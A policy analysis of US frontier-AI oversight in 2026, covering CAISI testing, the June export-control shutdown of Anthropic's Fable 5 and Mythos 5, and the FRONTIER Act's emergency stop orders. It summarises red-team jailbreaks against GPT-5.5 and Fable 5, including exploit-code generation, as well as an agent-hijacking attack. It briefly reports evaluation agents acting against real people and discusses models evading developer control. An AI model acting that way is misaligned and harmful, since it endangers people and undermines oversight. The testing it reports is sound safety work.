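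The sharpest criticism comes from Khan (2026), in a provision-by-provision critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The critique takes its title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from OpenAI's paper. Khan mainly argues that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If CAISI is overloaded, the deadline passes and the model ships, so the requirement is weakest when several powerful models arrive together. A draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects shortfalls in funding for expert salaries and classified computing facilities rather than for the tests themselves, which are comparatively cheap to run.

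Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, CAISI would be testing one or two models at any time if each test took three weeks, and about six if each took 90 days. According to Ball, CAISI's staff have not always been able to work. They were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Mythos, and could not even communicate with other agencies.

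Technical problems can have the same effect. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that UK AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its AI agents acted against real people during a test. It resumed most of its evaluation work only around the end of September. Under OpenAI's rule, a developer whose deadline fell during such a pause could have released a model without the most important cyber tests.

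Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension would fix the problem with the deadline, but it would also give the government a modest power to delay a release, which an advisory institute is meant to avoid. And it would help only when an evaluation ran late. If CAISI finished on time and found that the model gave substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer could still release it the next day.

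Khan grants that OpenAI's design has an advantage, since no single official could act as a censor between a company and the public. Khan considers disclosure combined with later liability workable for most risks but too late for the worst ones, because neither can undo a catastrophe.

### What advice has changed so far

Developers have repeatedly changed their safeguards after an institute's tests. In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI built an attack that combined ordinary software flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problems within one business day of hearing about them. It also describes repeated rounds in which UK AISI attacked its safeguards against biological misuse and OpenAI strengthened them, continuing through the release of GPT-5.

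In 2026, UK AISI's testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that defeated the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, as The Decoder reports. OpenAI updated its protections several times. But a configuration problem stopped the institute from checking whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute could find the fault and prompt a repair, but it could not make OpenAI delay the release until someone had confirmed that the repair worked.

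The clearest change in release timing is the limited release of GPT-5.6, but it came too soon after the action against Anthropic to show how much advice alone influences developers. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* recounts that Anthropic changed the safeguards on Fable 5 in June 2026, but under an order, and that the Commerce Department lifted the ban afterwards.

These cases are good evidence that skilled government testers find faults that developers have missed and want to fix. Where the repair time is known, the fix was quick. None of the cases shows a company giving up months of revenue because an institute that could not stop a release advised a delay. Ball points out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, so following such advice would be expensive.

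### If a developer refuses

One objection is that a developer could release a model despite a damning report and face no consequences. Supporters answer that the developer would face bad publicity, legal liability and the loss of government business.

Public pressure on a company depends on someone publishing the test results. Under today's voluntary agreements, CAISI does not have to publish, and an institute that promises confidentiality to win a company's trust cannot easily threaten it with exposure. OpenAI's plan would make disclosure compulsory, though companies would then be somewhat less candid. A published warning would probably frighten business customers and insurers, but attackers would also learn from it which model to try.

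Liability could be a stronger deterrent, because a company that ignored a written government warning would struggle to persuade a court that it had been careful. OpenAI says the law should give developers no blanket protection from responsibility for severe harms. Khan replies that this position sets no standard, since Congress would still have to define how much care a developer owes, who may sue, and whether following the rules counts as a defence. Even under a well-drafted rule, a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters less as the possible harm grows.

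OpenAI would ban federal agencies from running unevaluated frontier models on government systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would go further. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) asked the government to reserve federal contracts for developers that had completed an evaluation and received a green light for release. A bad result would then have a consequence without anything being banned, but only for companies that want the government's business.

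One dispute has already tested how much pressure federal purchasing can put on a developer. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not drop contract terms barring their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept the terms and was still fighting the government in court that June, according to R Street. A large developer can evidently withstand losing federal customers when it cares enough about the point in dispute. The episode should also worry anyone who favours purchasing rules because they seem less open to political abuse than a stop power, since a president used federal purchasing to punish a company over a policy disagreement.

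## The case for using existing national-security powers, and the June 2026 shutdown

A government that discovers a danger in a model already on sale may not have time to wait for a new law, so some people think it should use its existing national-security powers. In the United States, the fastest of these is export control. The Commerce Department can write to a single company to say that a product now needs a licence before any foreigner may have it, and the requirement is binding as soon as the letter arrives. Officials don't need a vote in Congress, a public consultation or a judge's permission.

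Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended this approach at a House hearing in July 2026. S&P Global (2026) reports his view that a letter imposing a new licence requirement does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications. He expected the government to write more rules on frontier models, though he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Asked what would make the next developer cooperate, he said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

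Officials can also fit a letter to a danger nobody foresaw and replace it with a better rule later, as the law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* offers a less flattering argument, suggesting that a government unwilling to consider broader safety rules may have only private, one-off orders to use.

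The US government has used export controls to block AI models once, in June 2026.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

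Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The finding reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Kessler would not confirm Jassy's role, but told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks of the model's spread.

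*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them.

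Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own staff, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

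### Eighteen days

More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless that weekend. Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, set out their argument in an opinion piece, *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. They said comparable capability was already available elsewhere, so the order took a tool away from defenders without removing the risk. Mozilla had used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 bugs, which it fixed in a single release of Firefox. In the week of the ban, the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K2.7-Code model for anyone to use, and another Chinese company, Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.2 days later. Krikorian did not claim that either matched Mythos. He also believed the officials who had seen the threat briefings, and accepted that export controls could gain some time.

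On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions. They asked which evaluations the decision was based on, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, what would persuade the department to lift the order, and who would decide (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). If Congress had written an emergency procedure in advance, it would already have settled most of these questions.

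Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic also tried to reproduce Amazon's results on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit.

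On 26 June Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place and lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded model, remained unavailable and came back last. That order makes sense if the worry was about who had access, since Lutnick could approve a list of infrastructure companies but not the general public.

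The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw and DW reported. Anthropic says its commitments include giving the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. No statute entitled the government to any of these commitments. Supporters of existing powers can fairly count them as a gain, but they are also evidence for critics who fear that officials will use a veto to extract concessions.

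If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the order denied attackers very little, because they could get the same help from a cheaper model. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, afterwards, on the particular flaws in Amazon's report. On 12 June, an official with a warning from a credible source had no such comparison and could not rule out that the technique would produce something worse. The best argument for the order is that it could stop access while people checked. That justifies a pause of a few days more easily than one of 18 days. Lutnick also did not state in his first letter what Anthropic had to show to end the pause.

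### CAISI's part

When members of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing risk was a job for CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. His answer implies that CAISI's tests informed the letter, but reporting by Transformer suggests that they had very little influence on it. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials afterwards. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

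Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness prompted the order.

CAISI has not published a report that could confirm or correct any of this. Officials had told it to pause its public reports on model reviews while they implemented Executive Order 14409, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised. Senator Budd raised the reported pause with two White House officials in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an evaluation justified the shutdown or whether officials acted mainly on Amazon's warning and their distrust of Anthropic.

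### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still under the order, the White House's cyber and science-policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release. Commerce did not send OpenAI an export-control letter, and CAISI was again only peripherally involved, according to Transformer.

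OpenAI limited its preview to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. The preview covered all three versions of GPT-5.6, Sol, Terra and Luna, although OpenAI described Terra as about as capable as the existing GPT-5.5.

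OpenAI presented its restrictions as voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's position. OpenAI had also given a practical reason to agree, calling the preview a "short-term step" and the strongest path to a wider release within weeks (quoted by Mayer Brown). Officials got a result similar to the Mythos arrangement, with named users first and the public later, but without needing a legal basis. Such a request is even faster than a letter and harder to challenge, because a court has no order to review. It also depends on the developer believing that the government could do something worse. Whether the government could lawfully do so depends on the authority behind the June letter.

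### The two grounds in the letter

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology with military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which it applies through the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, it can send a company an is-informed letter, which is a notice that a particular export now needs a licence. Commerce has sent such letters fairly often to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers whose purchases might help a weapons programme. Just Security notes that the letters often precede a public rule. The scope was new in June 2026, because Commerce had previously left these models uncontrolled and now required a licence for every foreigner, anywhere in the world.

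Lutnick cited two provisions. One, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The military-intelligence provision fits part of the government's concern. Models that can find and exploit software flaws would interest a foreign intelligence service, and Mayer Brown accepts that the public record supports a finding of risk. A different Gizmodo article reported that officials had also worried that entities connected to China had gained access to Mythos. That concern fits the regulation much better than Amazon's jailbreak does.

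But the provision concerns particular countries, and Lutnick's letter also covered Canadian and Japanese customers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the letter, calls the choice of provision odd and points out that Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. Commerce could answer that spies lie about who they are, so a ban limited to declared Chinese and Russian users would be easy to evade. That is a sensible reason for a broad ban, but the regulation may not allow one. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for applying the regulation worldwide.

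The emerging-technology provision has no such list of countries, but it presents a procedural difficulty. The four House members asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public-notice process that, in their reading, the same section of the Act requires before designating a technology. The question is serious because Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place. He said none was required, but he was comparing is-informed letters with licence applications, which does not settle what the Act requires for designating a new technology.

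### Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Commerce's export rules apply to a technology only if it is exported, even when the department has the authority to control it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented. Customers abroad typed questions and received answers, but never had a copy of either model.

Only the rule on deemed exports could cover a foreigner inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Showing controlled blueprints to an engineer from India in California, for example, counts as an export to India. The dispute is over whether letting someone use a model "releases" it in this sense.

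Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things Commerce might be trying to control. Control of the model weights is the easiest to justify, because the weights are plainly technology. But customers never receive the weights, so this control would affect only Anthropic employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Some of them might be the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

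Commerce could instead argue that the model's answers are the technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and tools for breaking into computers can be controlled items. An answer explaining how to build one might qualify, and Anthropic clearly sends the model's answers to users. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the June letter named the models, not any category of answer, and did not identify a controlled item that the answers would help someone build. The letter also covered answers that no model had yet written, and the bureau itself says that potential access to technology is not a release.

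The broadest claim, that any use of the model is an export, faces the most contrary evidence. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which industry has relied on ever since, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules when no software or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend controls to such use. The bill would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

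The government's best reply is that ordinary use of a model begins to look like a transfer if a rival can copy much of the model's ability that way. In distillation, someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this to its models. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes do this, yet the rule on deemed exports excludes object code. The comparison is good, but distillation may be easier and more valuable than recovering source code, and a judge might give that difference some weight.

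The regulations also exempt software that its maker has widely disseminated, which the essay describes as a plausible defence for Anthropic. The government's position is awkward because, if letting someone use Fable 5 counts as handing over the model, Anthropic had arguably already handed it to the public. The defence would be weaker for Mythos 5, which had only a few approved users.

Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible, and the Harvard Law Review essay called it novel and uncertain, but their views are closer than those words suggest. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before the letter became public, and was judging export-control law in general. He too thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. In his view, a ban on all foreign access would need a preventive justification, namely that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop dangerous answers from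 reaching foreigners. The ban's legality would then depend on the same disputed fact as its wisdom. The letter's published text supports the doubters, because Lutnick neither identified dangerous outputs nor explained why the filters were inadequate.

To make future use of this power easier to defend, Commerce could, as Mayer Brown suggests, write a technical description of the capability that worries it and publish a temporary control on every model that fits. The control would use a category that the regulations keep for newly controlled items. A published threshold would answer the complaint that the government had singled out one company, but it would not resolve whether hosted use is an export.

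### The Legion LegalTech suit

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the directive, and indicated that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic was not a party. Legion argued that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the separate law on economic emergencies, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

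Legion dropped the case once the models were available again. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, says that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption. No judge has ruled on whether access to a hosted model is an export.

The next plaintiff will have trouble getting a ruling too, because an order lasting 18 days will usually end before a court can decide whether it was lawful. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts the department's decisions from challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual route for suing a federal agency, so a company has to argue that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution. The uncertainty helps the government in the short run, because few developers will risk criminal penalties to test whether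 an order is lawful. But if a developer did refuse during a real emergency, officials might find out only then that they lacked the power to stop it.

### Other emergency powers, and training inside the United States

Export controls are also limited to transfers to foreigners, which better drafting cannot change. Commerce could bar Anthropic's foreign staff from handling a model's weights, and this might badly disrupt a training run at a company that depends on those staff. But it could not use export law to stop American employees from training a model on computers in the United States, or from using that model inside the company. Officials who feared what a partly trained model might do would need a different power to stop its training.

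The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency block transactions and property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury already uses it to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia, so it could cover foreign customers of a hosted model more naturally than export law does. The act also exempts "informational materials", an exception originally meant to keep books, films and news out of trade embargoes. Legion argued in its complaint that the exception covers Fable 5 and its answers. The argument is stronger for the answers, which are mostly text, than for the model, which is a running service.

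In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that the emergency-powers law does not let a president impose tariffs. The justices would not read a power to tax into a general power to regulate imports. The ruling makes it riskier for a president to claim a large new power under old statutory language. A ban on foreign access would still be easier to defend than the tariffs were, because the law expressly allows a president to prohibit certain foreign transactions. A halt to training would be harder to justify, because the emergency must stem largely from a threat abroad and an American company's work on its own computers involves no obvious foreign transaction. A government lawyer might point to the company's foreign investors, but using that link to address a domestic danger would stretch the law a long way.

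A related order, Executive Order 13873, concerns foreign adversaries exploiting American information technology. The Harvard Law Review essay observes that the order is designed for risky imports, so it offers little help with a model built in the United States.

Supply-chain rules let the government keep a risky supplier out of its own systems. The Pentagon used them against Anthropic in 2026, after the dispute over contract terms. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation and that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a divided appeals panel in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Claude on security grounds (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security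 Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Whoever wins, these rules cover only what the government and its contractors may buy, so Anthropic could keep training models and selling them to everyone else.

Of the existing powers, the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to demand test results, comes closest to letting a president stop training. It also lets a president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president could conceivably use the allocation power to commandeer a data centre for government work, and a developer that lost its computers would have to stop training. But before controlling the general civilian market for a material such as chips, the president has to find that it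 is scarce and essential to defence. Congress wrote these provisions to get things made. Using them to prevent a model from being made would reverse that purpose, and no president has tried it on an AI developer.

A president without a suitable statute could claim a constitutional power to act in an emergency. President Truman tried this in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months.

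## The case for a temporary emergency stop order

The export-control letter that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 did not explain why the restriction was necessary or what Anthropic had to do to end it, and no judge ruled on whether it was lawful. Supporters of an emergency order want Congress to settle those matters in advance. An official could still stop a model within days, but only after making a finding defined in the statute. The order would expire on a set date unless the official justified it again, and the company could contest it.

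Anthropic supports a power of this kind, even though the June order applied to its own models. The Center for American Progress, which criticised that episode as de facto licensing, also wants a temporary power, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would write the idea into law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Both were introduced on 23 July, about three weeks after Fable 5 came back.

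One argument is that the alternatives leave gaps, since an advisory institute cannot stop a release and export controls cannot stop Americans from training a model in the United States. A president without a suitable statute will also be tempted to stretch an unsuitable one when there is no time for debate. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte adds the benefit of predictability, promising developers "clear rules of the road", and his co-sponsor Scott Franklin stresses that the bill is aimed at only a handful of companies.

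The idea is older than the June shutdown. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in 2022 as part of a larger bill, would have let a minister order a company to stop using a "high-impact" system or offering it to others. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the system's use created a serious risk of imminent harm. Harm to one person, including economic loss, would have been enough, so the test was much looser than the FRONTIER Act's. The order could not have stopped training. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

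In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model law that combined emergency powers with a permit system for advanced AI, to be run by a new federal agency. Congress did not adopt it. The FRONTIER Act includes the emergency power but not the permits. Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department each year and pay a fee, but officials would have no discretion to turn them down.

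### What the Secretary of Commerce would have to find

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict work on a model after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

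The harm must also come about in one of three ways. The model might give someone assistance that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It might carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

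These numbers describe a possible future event, and the bill sets no minimum probability for it. An evaluation result could therefore support an order from the Secretary before anyone has used the model to cause harm.

The word "imminent" is also less restrictive than it appears. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and those adjectives describe the risk, not the harm. If a model gives real help with a pathogen, the risk arguably exists today, even if no attacker could be ready for two years. A judge might still apply the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but a Secretary who wanted to act early would have a respectable argument from the text.

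The bill disregards a risk from information that people can already find in substantially similar form, but only if they can find it somewhere other than in another general-purpose model. In the June dispute, Anthropic's tests showing that rival models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5 would not meet that condition, but evidence that the flaws already appeared in public databases would. Anthropic might do better with the requirement that help with a weapon be "not publicly available", since the bill makes no exception there for help that is available from other models. This difference between the two clauses will matter more as several companies reach the same capability within weeks of each other.

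The FRONTIER Act would cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, so they could never use section 8 against a dangerous model trained with less computation. The bill also covers only models built for general use, which excludes specialised tools for designing proteins or viruses. President Biden's reporting rule had a separate, much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. The FRONTIER Act has no such threshold, although biological weapons are among the harms it names.

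### How a dangerous finding would reach the Secretary

The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This duty would apply to companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would see unredacted records and review internal use as well as products on sale. It would report at least every six months. If it decided between reports that an earlier favourable assessment no longer held, it would have seven days to send the government a supplement.

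The bill would require a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours. At present, a company can keep an alarming uplift trial to itself until it releases the model. Under the bill, the company's verifier could find the trial in the company's records and refer it.

The verifier would still have a difficult judgement to make. A referral requires it to conclude both that the developer's precautions are inadequate and that the inadequacy poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill calls precautions adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would therefore have to weigh benefits such as faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and could reasonably decide that the company's promised filters made the benefits greater than the risk.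 Section 8 requires the Secretary to find only an imminent catastrophic risk, so the Secretary could stop a model even if the verifier had decided that its benefits outweighed its risk.

The verifier has mixed incentives. The developer hires it and presumably pays it, which gives it a reason not to cause trouble, though the Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest. But the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier can show that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier in doubt therefore does better to put the problem in writing. Lawsuits are little threat to it, because the bill makes it immune from claims over a catastrophe unless someone proves wilful misconduct.

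The Secretary could also act without a referral. Developers below the top tier would have no verifier, so a warning about them would have to come from CAISI, an incident report or a tip like Amazon's in June. The same would be true for every developer at first, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest companies would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Section 8 has no such delay, so for perhaps a year and a half the Secretary would have the power to stop a model without the assessors who are supposed to supply the evidence.

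The bill also does not guarantee that the government will test the model. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a formal finding, but only "if the Secretary has published methods" for doing so, and nothing in section 8 requires the Secretary to publish any. Publishing methods would help companies prepare, but a department that wanted more discretion could avoid the assessment by not publishing them. Deleting the condition and setting a deadline for publishing the methods would fix this.

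### What an order could stop

A section 8 order could stop a developer from deploying a model, using it internally or developing it, which would include training. This is the largest addition to the government's existing powers.

The FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary to limit a stop order to certain users, purposes or means of access, or to the period in which a specified safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could forbid a public release until a new filter to block a jailbreak was working, or ban internal use until the company improved its security against theft of the model weights.

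Giving outsiders access to a model mainly so they can evaluate it does not count as deployment. An order suspending only deployment would therefore still allow CAISI or METR to test a repaired version, and the company would need such a test to get the order lifted.

Two gaps remain. The bill treats storage alone as a possible source of catastrophic risk, because someone might steal the model's weights, but it does not list storage among the activities that an order can restrict. If a company obeyed an order by shutting the model down but left the weights on a badly protected server, the Secretary would have no clear power under section 8 to make it protect them. The second gap concerns training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run of the required size, but the definition of a frontier model covers one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company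 could argue that an unfinished model below that threshold is not yet covered. The argument would fail once the run passed the threshold, or if the company was building on an earlier model whose computing already counted towards the total.

Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would cover any version of the suspended model made by changing its weights, whether by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another model. It would also cover any model developed after the order that was trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal workings. Without this rule, a developer could evade the order by renaming a lightly altered copy.

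The rule on outputs could reach much further. Developers now use their models to write code and produce training material, so a suspended model may have contributed heavily to the company's next one. The bill does not define "a substantial part". A company might have to audit its training data before it knew which projects could continue, and a Secretary could in effect halt its whole line of development by naming a single model in an order.

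The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly worked with them on the forbidden activity. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights or a foreign rival that had trained its own model on the original model's answers.

### The timetable from finding to expiry

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and can come before any technical assessment. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the company notice, some kind of hearing and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too pressing for that, the Secretary must explain the urgency in writing and promptly offer the company a chance to fix the problem after the order is issued. A final order requires the full written finding.

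The table shows how long a halt could last if the verifier took all of its 72 hours and the Secretary acted on the day of the referral. The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary, so day 3 is an optimistic assumption.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 3 | The verifier refers the matter, and the Secretary serves a provisional order |
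| 13 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 43 | Last day for the Secretary to rule, if the request came on day 13 |
| 48 | The provisional order lapses, 45 days after service, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 138 | A final order made on day 48 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer could shorten a provisional order by requesting a hearing early. The order lapses seven days after the Secretary rules on the hearing or at the 45-day limit, whichever comes first. A developer that requested a hearing on day 3 would be due a ruling by day 33, and the order would end by day 40.

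The deadlines also constrain the government somewhat. Once a company has asked for a hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order only after a ruling and while the provisional order is still in effect. If the department missed its deadline and let day 48 pass, it would lose the provisional order and could not serve another for the same activity unless the facts had materially changed.

Final orders have no overall time limit. The Secretary could renew one every 90 days as long as each renewal rested on a new finding about current facts. The orders are temporary in the sense that officials must keep justifying them. If officials did so, a model could stay off the market for a year or more.

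At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not explain how much evidence is adequate, and the Secretary may choose the hearing officer. But the Secretary must give the company all the information behind the order, with no exception for classified material. This protects the company well, but may be unworkable in the cases where the government knows most. For example, an official who relied on an intelligence report about a foreign buyer would have to show it to the company or base the order on something else.

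The company could also ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. The order would have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would be enough. If the company met the criteria, or if the risk no longer existed, the Secretary would have to rescind the order. Stating the criteria in advance would make it harder for the Secretary to add demands at the end of a negotiation, such as the commitments Anthropic made in June, though the Secretary would still write the criteria.

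### When a court could look at the order

No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or unlawful, a standard that usually favours officials on technical questions.

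If the bill had been law during the June shutdown, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic a preliminary basis for the order, tell it how to get the order lifted, and send Congress a copy within three days. Anthropic would also have had a formal way to present its new filter. This would have been an improvement on the letter it received. But an order served on 12 June could have run until 27 July, and Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. There would have been no final order, and so no lawsuit about whether the evidence had met the test.

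A company could not force a final decision either. If it skipped the hearing, the Secretary could issue a final order after day 13 but would not have to. A Secretary who doubted that an order would survive in court could let the temporary order lapse on day 48, after keeping a product off the market for 45 days.

The bill makes a narrow exception for constitutional claims. A developer could go to court at once to argue that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. The exception does not clearly cover a developer that accepts the statute as valid but accuses the Secretary of using it as punishment. Such misuse is plausible, given the August ruling that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation.

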